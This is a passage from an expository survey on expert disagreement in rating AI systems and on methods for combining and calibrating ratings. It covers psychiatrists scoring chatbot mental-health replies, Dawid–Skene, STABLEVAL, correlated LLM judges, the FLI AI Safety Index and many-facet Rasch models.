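One of the researchers' main pieces of evidence is that C gave a 2 to 163 (96%) of the 170 replies that A gave a 4 for boundaries. But C gave a 2 to 92% of all the replies, so about 157 of the 170 would have been 2s even if C's scores had been unrelated to A's. The 96% therefore adds little to the fact that C nearly always gave a 2. That could also happen if C used a lower part of the scale.

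The researchers also interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but a constant gap between raters can also make alpha negative. If three raters gave every reply a 4, a 4 and a 2, alpha would be about −0.5. Alpha can even be negative when raters agree. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), alpha was negative for the four chatbots on which raters agreed most, because those chatbots' scores hardly varied.

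The ICC for boundaries suggests that the psychiatrists did not rank the replies in opposite orders. It is tiny, but its 95% confidence interval (0.051 to 0.123) is above zero, which means that their scores tended, on average, to rise and fall together. They agreed weakly on which replies were better, although they disagreed strongly about how good the replies were.

General severity cannot explain all of C's scores, however. C gave the lowest scores for boundaries and empathy but the highest on both harm factors, so raising all of C's scores to match A's average would widen the gap on harm. The researchers take C's high harm scores to mean that C saw more danger in the replies, and they describe a unified philosophy in which AI replies are both more harmful and less helpful. Yet in their rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C considered the replies less dangerous than the other two experts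 did. A philosophy in which the replies are harmless but inadequate would be just as coherent, so coherence is weak evidence for either reading.

Unlike the scores, the interviews show that A and C judged boundaries by different standards. C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. A was satisfied if a reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C's long run of 2s therefore probably came from a deliberate rule rather than carelessness.

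That rule may come as much from the rubric as from a philosophy. A score of 2 was for replies that had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 required a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. A reply that had no disclaimer but stayed within its role and recommended seeing a doctor partly fits both descriptions. C apparently scored such replies on the missing disclaimer, and A on the recommendation. Separate yes/no questions about the disclaimer and the recommendation might have produced close agreement, and the psychiatrists could then have argued directly about whether disclaimers matter.

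The interviews also took place after the scoring, and the researchers analysed them to explain patterns they had already found. People can sincerely give reasons they did not have in mind at the time. No one scored the same reply twice, so nobody knows how often the psychiatrists would have disagreed with themselves. The rate could be high. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

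Finally, only one psychiatrist represents each philosophy, so it is impossible to separate the philosophy from that person's specialty, experience or habits. Three raters are also too few to show how common each view is. Even if the researchers had picked them at random, finding C's view in one of three would be compatible with anything from about 1% to 91% of psychiatrists sharing it. The researchers call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels.

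### Clinicians who agreed

Another project suggests that clearer rules can greatly reduce disagreement. VERA-MH, developed at the mental health company Spring Health, tests how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early round in which 15 clinicians rated 75 simulated conversations. Pairs of clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time, which the developers blamed on limited training and unclear answer options.

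Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, revised the rubric and trained the next group of raters more thoroughly. Six clinicians then rated 90 new conversations, three clinicians to each, on a form with 30 specific items. Alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians agreed on 74.7% of the ratings.

The clinicians agreed partly because the rubric had already settled questions like the one that divided A and C. Under the rubric, failing to disclose that the chatbot is an AI is "suboptimal", so a clinician who considers such reminders pointless still has to mark the chatbot down. Their agreement shows that clinicians can apply a standard consistently, but not that they all believe in it. The developers expect the rubric to change as the consensus on best practice evolves (*VERA-MH*, 2026).

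The clinicians and researchers all worked for Spring Health, and the clinicians received feedback between batches. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the shared employer may have inflated agreement. Even so, the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst, "high potential for harm". The form makes such extreme disagreements more likely because a different answer to one item can move a rating from one extreme to the other.

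Other studies suggest that how much experts agree depends heavily on what they are asked. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional-support replies, with a kappa of 0.80 for soothing the user but 0.40 for endorsement. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026), experts chose which therapy-style replies they preferred, which left each expert to apply their own standard, and kappa was never above about 0.12.

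Missing information is another source of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 yes/no judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Unlike the psychiatrists, they differed little in severity, which accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. The kind of uncertainty in the health question mattered more:

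| Uncertainty in the health question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed no more often where medicine has no clear answer than where it does, perhaps because they agreed that a good reply should admit the uncertainty. Better test questions could reduce some disagreement, but these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

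The psychiatrists also lacked context. B explained that a rater has to imagine who will receive the reply, and said, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Some of their apparent differences in philosophy may therefore have arisen because the three of them imagined different patients.

### Keeping disagreement as data

Some researchers want evaluators to keep conflicting ratings instead of reducing them to one. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, call this data perspectivism. In its weak form, evaluators collect many ratings of each item, then combine them. In its strong form, they keep all the ratings to train and test AI models. Basile and colleagues argue that majority voting presents the majority's view as truth and discards useful information about borderline cases. They extend this argument to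 medicine, where pathologists grading ovarian cancer slides had a kappa of only 0.25. They accept that the approach needs more raters and leaves no single answer to test a model against.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early example. The researchers asked 123 people in the United States to rate the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. Most such projects use three to five raters per conversation. Safety experts also labelled all 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases, with the experts choosing "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% and the reverse in 4%.

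A majority label does not show how close the vote was. If 100 raters judge whether conversations are safe, one with a 51 to 49 vote and one with a 100 to 0 vote can both be labeled "safe". A developer who can see the split can send the 51 to 49 conversation for review.

Keeping every rating would also mean keeping careless ones. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Psychiatrist C's 2s might have looked suspicious under a similar check if C had not explained them in an interview. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge they need better ways to distinguish sincere disagreement from noise.

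*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to remove noisy ratings while preserving systematic disagreement between groups. On synthetic data, the model recovered the true ratings better than traditional methods. It could do little for a panel of three in which each person is the only member of their group.

Keeping individual ratings does not guarantee that dissenters will count, either. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms that predict how individual people will rate a text. The algorithms were generally less accurate for people who tended to disagree with others, who are also the people majority voting leaves out.

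### Single decisions and mistaken raters

A critic of perspectivism can argue that decisions need one answer. A developer must either release a chatbot or hold it back, and a reply either includes a disclaimer or doesn't. Leaving the ratings uncombined only passes the choice to whoever reads them. Some raters are also simply wrong. The psychiatrists' rubric describes a reply that recommends cold plunges as a cure for psychosis and tells the user to stop taking medication. An expert who gave that reply a 5 for correctness would be making a dangerous mistake, and calling the score a perspective would make it harder to challenge.

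The point about decisions is right, but a single decision does not require a single score for every reply. The developer can keep the scores separate until the decision and then explain which rule settled it. A compromise can also be sensible even if it matches no expert's own judgement, which is what the researchers who studied the psychiatrists object to. For example, a speed limit of 90 can be sensible when one expert wants 80 and another wants 100. But averaging can hide what the experts disagreed about. The psychiatrists' average score for boundaries, 3.16, looks like mediocre performance and does not show that one added sentence might have satisfied C.

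Basile and colleagues expect some divergent ratings to come from error, inattention or negligence. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences between AI answers. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those.

Evaluators can look for errors by asking raters for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had raters explain every label they gave in a language task and then judge whether each label and its explanation were valid. This separates a valid minority answer from a mistake. Psychiatrist A, for example, might accept C's reason for a 2 while still preferring a 4, but neither would likely accept a defence of the cold plunges. Evaluators cannot use this method to catch a mistake that the whole panel shares.

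### Questions of fact, questions about standards and mixed questions

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends working out how far disagreement on a task is noise or meaningful before deciding how to treat it. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) warns that the boundary between tasks with and without a single right answer is still poorly defined. One task can contain both kinds of question, so it is more practical to sort the questions:

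| Type of question | Example | What disagreement means | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Does the reply give a crisis number that works in the user's country? | Someone is wrong or lacks information | Check the number |
| About standards | Must a chatbot remind a distressed user that it is an AI? | Experts want different things, even if they agree on the facts | Record the reasons, have someone accountable choose a rule, and write it into the rubric |
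| Mixed | Is this reply safe for someone who hints at suicide? | Either or both | Ask about the facts and the standard separately |

Some factual questions, such as a patient's suicide risk, are hard to check. The psychiatrists' study cites a meta-analysis in which clinicians' judgements of this risk were only marginally better than chance. When two clinicians disagree about it, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. Averaging their judgements is reasonable, provided their errors are not too closely correlated.

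A view that looks like a philosophy may also contain a factual claim. B believes that a cold reply drives people away, and a developer could test this by comparing how many users seek help after warm and cold replies. If A and B still wanted different things from a chatbot after seeing the results, their remaining disagreement would be about standards.

An invented example shows why it helps to separate the two parts of a mixed question. Three experts consider a reply to a person who hints at suicide. Each estimates how many of 100 such users would fail to seek help after reading it, and how many failures would be acceptable:

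| Expert | Estimated failures | Highest acceptable number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | Safe |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | Unsafe |
| 3 | 30 | 15 | Unsafe |

The panel votes two to one that the reply is unsafe, and Experts 2 and 3 appear to agree. If a follow-up study then finds that the true number is 10, Expert 3 should switch to "safe", which reverses the vote. Expert 2 has no reason to switch, having already believed the number was 10 when voting "unsafe".

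## Ways of combining ratings

An organisation that has collected several ratings usually needs one result, such as a winner or a list of systems that pass. The rule that produces this result can matter as much as the ratings. Take the invented scores that illustrated the intraclass correlation, in which a developer, a user and a domain expert rated four AI systems from 1 to 5. The column headings below repeat their scores in that order, and each row applies a different rule:

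| Rule | A (5, 4, 3) | B (4, 3, 2) | C (4, 2, 3) | D (3, 2, 1) | Systems that reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, equal weights | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | A, B, C |
| Mean, expert 0.6, others 0.2 each | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.6 | A, C |
| Mean, user 0.6, others 0.2 each | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | A, B |
| Median | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | A, B, C |
| Minimum | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | A |

B and C tie when all three raters have equal weight. The developer gave both systems a 4, so the developer's weight doesn't affect which one ranks higher. The user scored B one point higher, and the expert scored C one point higher. B therefore ranks higher if the user has more weight than the expert, and C ranks higher if the expert has more.

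### What each rule assumes

A mean lets one rater's high score make up for another's low score. C reaches 3.0 because the developer's 4 offsets the user's 2. This is reasonable if all three raters were estimating the same thing and made different errors. It is harder to defend if the user gave a 2 because people like them cannot use the system, since the developer's 4 does not make it usable for them. A mean also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

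The median is the middle score, so a single exaggerated score has limited effect on it. If the developer gave D a 5 instead of a 3, D's mean would rise from 2.0 to 2.67, but its median would stay at 2. With three raters, a pass mark on the median works like a majority vote, because a median of 3 means that at least two raters gave a 3 or more. However, the median does not show how strongly the minority objects. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same median as scores of 3, 3 and 1.

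Requiring a 3 from every rater gives each of them a veto. This makes sense when only one group can see a certain kind of fault, such as a security hole that the developer knows about. But it also lets one mistaken or severe rater fail a good system. If each rater independently has a 10% chance of wrongly failing a good system, a panel of three would reject it 27% of the time, and a panel of ten 65% of the time. To reduce this risk, an organisation can ask several people in each group, average their scores, and require every group's average to reach the pass mark.

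### Choosing the weights

With equal weights, a group's influence depends on how many of its members the organisation invites. If a second developer joins the panel of three, developers have half the total weight instead of a third. Averaging within each group first prevents this, although someone still has to define the groups and decide whether they should count equally.

The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives weights by comparing two things at a time. A buyer might decide that the expert's view matters three times as much as either the user's or the developer's, and that the user's and the developer's views matter equally. The weights are then 0.6 for the expert and 0.2 each for the user and the developer.

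People's comparisons often conflict. If the expert matters three times as much as the user, and the user three times as much as the developer, the expert should matter nine times as much as the developer. A buyer who says "three times" for that pair too is inconsistent. The process finds the weights that best fit the three answers, about 0.58 for the expert, 0.28 for the user and 0.14 for the developer. It also calculates a consistency ratio, here about 0.12, which is slightly above the usual limit of 0.10, so the buyer should reconsider the answers. A low ratio shows only that a buyer's answers fit together, since another buyer could be just as consistent and favour the user.

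Weights can also come from a formula based on what is known about each rater. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Judge*, had an AI model play panels of five imaginary users, who rated screenshots of AI-generated interfaces. Each panel member's weight was proportional to

1 + 0.5*e* + 0.5*r*,

where *e* is expertise and *r* is representativeness, meaning how well the person matches the product's intended users and how often they use such products. Both range from 0 to 1, so nobody can count more than twice as much as anyone else.

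Suppose the developer in the four-system example has an *e* of 0.8 and an *r* of 0.2, the user has 0.2 and 1, and the expert has 1 and 0.4. Their weights are then 0.31, 0.33 and 0.35, and C leads B by only 2.98 to 2.96. A formula that keeps the weights this close to equal rarely changes the equal-weight ranking unless systems are nearly tied.

The panels' scores correlated at 0.92 with human ratings of the same screenshots. The correlation fell to 0.89 when Wu and colleagues removed both the weighting and a discussion stage, but they did not test the weighting separately. Their human benchmark was also a plain average of five people's ratings, so a close match to it cannot show that experts deserve extra weight.

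Weights can instead reflect how accurately each rater has answered questions with known answers, a form of calibration. An organisation should try several defensible sets of weights before debating which is best. Every rater scored A at least as high as every other system, so no set of weights can put another system ahead of A. The choice of weights matters only if the organisation also needs to choose between B and C.

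### The Delphi method and group discussion

Raters can also come closer to agreement before anyone combines their scores. In the Delphi method, which began at the American research organisation RAND in the 1950s, experts give ratings and reasons anonymously. The organiser shows everyone the group's answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their own. This repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons can show that someone misunderstood a question.

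For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. Among other things, the experts rated the vulnerability of groups such as users and developers to each of 24 AI risks on a scale from 1 to 5. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if 90% of the experts were within one point of the median. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14% of those with a median of 3.

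This contrast is partly arithmetic. A median of 5 requires at least half the experts to choose the top score, whereas a median of 3 can come from answers spread evenly over the whole scale. Reporting only the medians would therefore hide whether the experts agreed that a problem was moderate or were divided.

After three rounds, the experts still disagreed on some things. When each picked the three risks that worried them most, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of their lists. Their comments also showed that some took the questions about the welfare of AI systems to be about harm to AI systems, while others took them to be about harm to people, so Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of the main charts.

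For the most severe risks, the study averaged the experts' probabilities. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), assuming organisations and governments took no additional measures. The interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average belief, so the real chance could lie well outside it if the experts share a mistaken assumption. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

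A Delphi study can be used to map disagreement instead of building consensus. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a two-round "Policy Delphi" with 29 European experts on AI governance. The first round was meant to find the issues on which they disagreed most. This version suits questions about standards, where the useful result is a list of positions and the reasons for them.

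Once raters have read each other's answers, their ratings are no longer independent. Suppose the user in the four-system example reads the expert's comments and raises C's score from 2 to 3. C's mean rises to 3.33, and C now has at least a 3 from everyone. The new score is better informed if the expert pointed out a feature that the user had missed, but if the user just deferred to the expert, the panel has lost one of its three opinions. A reader can't tell from the scores alone which happened.

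Discussion can increase agreement much more than accuracy. After Wu and colleagues' simulated users read one another's ratings and arguments, the average standard deviation within a panel fell from 0.283 to 0.134 points, and 43% of panels agreed completely. Yet discussion and weighting together reduced the average gap between the panels' scores and the human scores only from 0.121 to 0.110 points. Human panels may behave differently, but as a precaution an organiser can easily keep the first-round scores, measure rater agreement on those, and publish them beside the final scores.

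### The Dawid–Skene model

Large evaluations often have thousands of items and no time for raters to discuss them. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's reliability without an answer key. It treats the true label of each item as unknown, and alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the raters' error rates.

Suppose three raters label 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Half of their results look like this:

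| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | 34 |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | 2 |
| Safe | Unsafe | Safe | 7 |
| Unsafe | Safe | Safe | 7 |

The other 50 answers are the mirror image, with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. **Guess the true labels.** A majority vote makes the 50 answers in the table safe and the other 50 unsafe.
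2. **Estimate each rater's error rates from those labels.** Raters 1 and 2 each disagree with the majority on 7 of the 50 safe answers, or 14%. Rater 3 disagrees on 2, or 4%. The rates for unsafe answers are the same.
3. **Use the error rates to estimate the labels again.** Take the two answers that only Rater 3 called unsafe. If such an answer is safe, Raters 1 and 2 were right and Rater 3 was wrong, which has a probability of 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.04 = 0.030. If it is unsafe, the probability is 0.14 × 0.14 × 0.96 = 0.019. Safe and unsafe answers are equally common, so the chance that this one is safe is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.019), or about 61%.
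4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.** Each of the two answers now counts as 61% safe and 39% unsafe when the error rates are estimated again.

The 61% falls to 52% in the next round, then to 48%, and settles at about 30%. Rater 3's estimated error rate drops to 1.8%, while the other two raters' rates rise to 17%. Rater 3, being more reliable, therefore overrules the other two, and the final label is "unsafe".

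This is because Rater 3 agrees with each of the other two raters on 82 answers, while the other two agree with each other on only 72. If all three make their errors independently, the best explanation is that Rater 3 is usually right.

The method needs a lot of data. On a five-point scale, it has to estimate 20 numbers per rater, because each rater has a separate set of error rates for each true score. In the four-system example each rater gave only four scores, so the method would be useless there. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a simpler alternative, GLAD, which estimates one ability for each rater and one difficulty for each item. *AGORA* (2026) also objects that the Dawid–Skene model sorts items into classes, so it does not fit a quality that varies continuously.

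### STABLEVAL and majority vote

The Dawid–Skene calculation produces a probability for each label, but evaluators often keep only the most likely label. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the probabilities. Each of the two disputed answers above would score 1 for safety under majority vote, 0 under the usual Dawid–Skene method and about 0.3 under STABLEVAL. A system's score is the average over all its answers.

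Bonagiri and colleagues compared the three methods on four sets of human ratings. They repeatedly left out some of the raters at random and measured how much the systems' ranks moved. The last three columns give the average standard deviation of a system's rank, so lower is steadier:

| Ratings | Raters | Systems | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (quality of chatbot answers) | 65 | 6 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
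| ConvAbuse (abuse in conversations) | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS (accuracy of summaries) | 169 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR (medical summaries) | 2 | 6 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

On MT-Bench, where raters were unanimous on only 17% of the answers, STABLEVAL's ranks moved about a quarter less than those from majority vote. But with all 65 raters, both methods put the six systems in the same order. On the two sets with only two systems, the ranking never changed under any method. On the small medical set, with two raters and 39 summaries, STABLEVAL was the least steady method.

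A rule can also be steady without being accurate, as one that always ranked systems alphabetically would be. To measure accuracy, Bonagiri and colleagues simulated ratings with known true scores. Dawid–Skene came closest to the true scores in every setting. STABLEVAL was usually more accurate than majority vote, and much more accurate when many raters were hostile. But with only three ratings per item, a common number in practice, STABLEVAL had a higher average squared error (0.0057) than majority vote (0.0048) or Dawid–Skene (0.0036).

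### When the majority shares a bias

Both models assume that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. In an invented case that breaks this assumption, 50 of 100 chatbot answers are safe and 50 are unsafe. Rater 3 labels all of them correctly. Raters 1 and 2 both trust a confident tone and label the same 20 unsafe answers as safe.

Majority vote gets those 20 answers wrong, and so does Dawid–Skene. Starting from the majority's labels, Dawid–Skene estimates that Raters 1 and 2 never err and that Rater 3 wrongly marks 20 of 70 safe answers as unsafe. Further rounds don't change these estimates. The model assumes that raters err independently, which makes the true explanation look unlikely. If two raters each missed 40% of the 50 unsafe answers independently, they would both miss only about 8 of the same ones, and each would also make mistakes the other didn't. As a result,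 the more the biased raters agree with each other, the higher the accuracy the model estimates for them.

AI models that act as raters often share errors in this way. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the benchmark was the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes is

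*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of raters and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18.

Majority vote among the nine models was right on 72.0% of the items, and Dawid–Skene on 70.7%. If the models had made their errors independently, majority vote should have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent errors, and no weighting of the votes can correct an item that every model got wrong. On another dataset, Dawid–Skene did slightly better than majority vote, by 89.5% to 88.7%. Choosing models from different companies helped little, since each of the three pairs with the most similar errors consisted of models from different companies.

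Newer methods try to account for errors that raters share. *CARE* (2026) estimates hidden factors that influence all the raters, such as a preference for long answers. *JABER* (2026) treats agreement as the result of either a correct label or a shared bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgements come in. But agreement alone may fit both explanations equally well. In the invented case, an organisation could find out which is right by having someone carefully check a few of the 20 disputed answers.

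A different problem arises when there is no true label. For example, the psychiatrist who gave almost every AI reply a 2 for boundaries was applying a strict rule about disclaimers. Dawid–Skene would give those scores almost no weight, because a rater who almost always gives the same score provides little information about which replies are better. When raters disagree about standards, a model that estimates "error rates" treats the dissenting view as noise, and its output does not show that this has happened.

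### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a prominent example of how the method of combining ratings affects what the public learns. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index, published in July, graded nine AI companies using 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered.

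Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, though not all of them graded every domain. Each reviewer gave each company one letter grade for a whole domain, rather than scoring the 37 indicators separately, and decided how much each indicator in that domain should count. The Institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

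| Company | Answered the survey | Overall score | Published grade | Grade if rounded to the nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | D− |
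| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F |

The published grades are consistent with always rounding down. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, though one passage of the Institute's text calls that score a C+. Rounding to the nearest letter would leave one failing company instead of three. The scores are therefore more informative than the letter grades that made the headlines.

The final average also lets strong domains make up for weak ones. Six companies avoided an F overall, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass if a pass required at least a D− in every domain. Meta would fail because of its F for existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

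Because the domains have equal weights, an indicator counts for more in a domain with fewer indicators. Existential safety has four indicators, and information sharing has ten. If a reviewer treated the indicators within each domain equally, each one on existential safety would be worth 4.2% of the overall score and each one on information sharing 1.7%. One of the information-sharing indicators is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. The five companies that answered have the five highest scores, but that indicator could explain only a small part of the gap between them and the others. The survey also gave them a chance to supply favourable evidence, and companies with better practices may have been more willing to answer.

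Readers cannot tell how much the reviewers agreed, or whether one severe reviewer lowered a domain's grade, because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C could mean that everyone chose a C, or that half chose an A and half an F. The Institute also does not state how many people graded each domain, so readers cannot tell how much each reviewer influenced the overall score. If two people graded one domain and six graded another, each reviewer in the first would have three times as much influence as each in the second.

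Differences between reviewers may also explain part of the gap in grades between domains, including the especially low grades for existential safety. Comparing companies within a domain is more reliable, if the same reviewers graded all nine.

The discretionary weights are just as hard to check. Military use of AI is one of the nine indicators for current harms, and several of the companies seek defence contracts. Yet according to the Institute's summary of the reviewers' comments, the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. Readers cannot work out how much this lowered Anthropic's grade, or what grades the other companies would have received if the reviewers had weighed it for them too.

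Even the order of the companies can be impossible to reproduce from the letters. Alibaba Cloud has the same letter as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in the sixth, but Z.ai ranks higher by 0.01 points because each letter covers a range of scores. The gap is so small that one reviewer changing one grade by one step could have reversed their order. Anthropic's first place is much more secure. Its letter is at least as high as every other company's in all six domains, so different domain weights would be unlikely to change the leader.

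The Institute did not fix the weights, so that experts could emphasise what they considered most critical, and it assigned them domains that matched their expertise. It gave them grading scales with absolute standards to keep expectations consistent. It acknowledges that discretion over the weights is in tension with consistency across reviewers, and that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. It gives no reason for keeping individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may protect a reviewer who grades a powerful company harshly, but the Institute could publish the number of reviewers and the spread of grades for each domain without naming anyone.

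The Institute also acknowledges limits in its evidence. It cannot verify individual company claims, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful. It often cannot tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses little. Its benchmarks and incident records probably understate current harms, some of which are hard to measure or to trace to one company.

Averaging does not remove a view that the whole panel shares. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers have significant concerns about advanced AI, and that the Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk. These concerns may be justified, but if they made the reviewers equally strict with every company, they would lower all the grades without changing the ranking.

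Mistral argues, as Axios also reports, that the index penalises it for releasing its models' weights, which it does so that customers can adapt the models and add their own safety controls. Releasing weights does affect the ranking, because one indicator is whether a company prevents others from removing a model's safeguards through further training. This is hard for any company that lets people download its models. Whether it should count against Mistral is partly a question of standards, because openness lets outsiders inspect the models but also lets misusers remove the safeguards. Mistral also scored lower because it had published no safety framework, which its openness does not explain.

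## Ways of calibrating ratings

Calibration has two aims. The first is to make raters comparable, so that a 3 from a strict expert and a 3 from a generous developer no longer count as the same result. The second is to make scores match reality, so that systems with high safety scores cause less harm. A panel can achieve the first without the second, because adjusting raters' scores to each other does not remove any bias they share.

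### Subtracting each rater's severity

The simplest correction compares each rater's average with the panel's. In the four-system example, the overall average is 3. The developer's scores average 4, the user's 2.75 and the expert's 2.25. Subtracting each rater's difference from 3 gives the corrected scores:

| | Developer | User | Expert | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Difference from 3** | **+1.00** | **−0.25** | **−0.75** | **0** |
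| System A | 4.00 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| System B | 3.00 | 3.25 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| System C | 3.00 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| System D | 2.00 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 2.00 |

The raters now agree more closely, with scores for A that differ by at most half a point instead of two. But each system's average is unchanged, because the three differences add up to zero. When every rater has scored every system, the correction can't change a ranking based on averages.

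Correcting ratings matters when different people rate different systems. Suppose only the expert rates A, only the developer rates D, and both systems get a 3. After correction, A has 3.75 and D has 2.00, close to the full panel's averages of 4 and 2.

The organiser can work out these corrections only if the raters have scored some systems in common. If the expert had scored only A and the developer only D, the two 3s could mean, for example, that the systems are equally good and the raters equally severe, or that A is two points better and the expert two points more severe. The link can be indirect, such as through a user who has scored some of the same systems as each of them. A single shared system gives an unreliable estimate, though. The developer scores two points higher than the expert on B but only one point higher on C, and averages 1.75 points higher across all four systems.

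*Rating, Judges and Fairness* (Linacre, 1998) describes ways to link raters, such as rotating the pairs or having everyone score a few common tasks. An organiser can also assign systems to raters at random and assume that the batches are about equally good, which is safe only if they are large. When each company assesses only its own product, there are no such links and no random assignment.

### The many-facet Rasch model

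Subtraction can produce impossible scores, since a 1 from the developer would become a 0. It also ignores the questions. A rater who happens to get the hardest ones will look severe. The many-facet Rasch model, which extends the work of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, estimates the quality of the systems, the difficulty of the questions and the severity of the raters together. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, give the basic equation, which for ratings of AI systems reads:

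ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *B* − *D* − *C* − *F*ₖ

- *P*ₖ is the probability that a rater gives a system the score *k* on a question, and *P*ₖ₋₁ the probability of the next score down.
- *B* is the system's quality.
- *D* is the question's difficulty, meaning how hard it is to earn a high score on it.
- *C* is the rater's severity.
- *F*ₖ is the height of the step from *k* − 1 to *k*, so the steps of the scale need not be equal.

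The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a system's quality is 1, the question's difficulty is 0, and the step from 3 to 4 is 0.5. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1 − 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. The odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are then about 2.7 to 1, so of the 3s and 4s this rater gives, 73% would be 4s. For a severe rater at +0.5, the share is 50%. If the system's quality were 4, the shares would be 98% for the lenient rater and 95% for the severe one. Severity therefore matters little when nearly every rater would give the higher score, whereas subtraction adjusts every score by the same amount.

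Software finds the values that make the actual scores most likely. Nobody has to rate everything, but the ratings must link all the raters, questions and systems in one network.

Linacre and colleagues applied the model to an exam for people who prepare tissue samples for microscopes. Fifteen thoroughly trained judges assessed 287 candidates on 15 tasks, with three judges sharing each candidate's tasks. The judges' severity ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits, a wider spread than chance could explain. One candidate scored 25 points out of 45 and another scored 33, but after adjusting for the judges' severity, the model estimated almost the same ability for both. With a pass mark of 30, only the second would have passed on raw scores. These two were an extreme case. Most candidates' ranks changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.976 between raw and adjusted scores.

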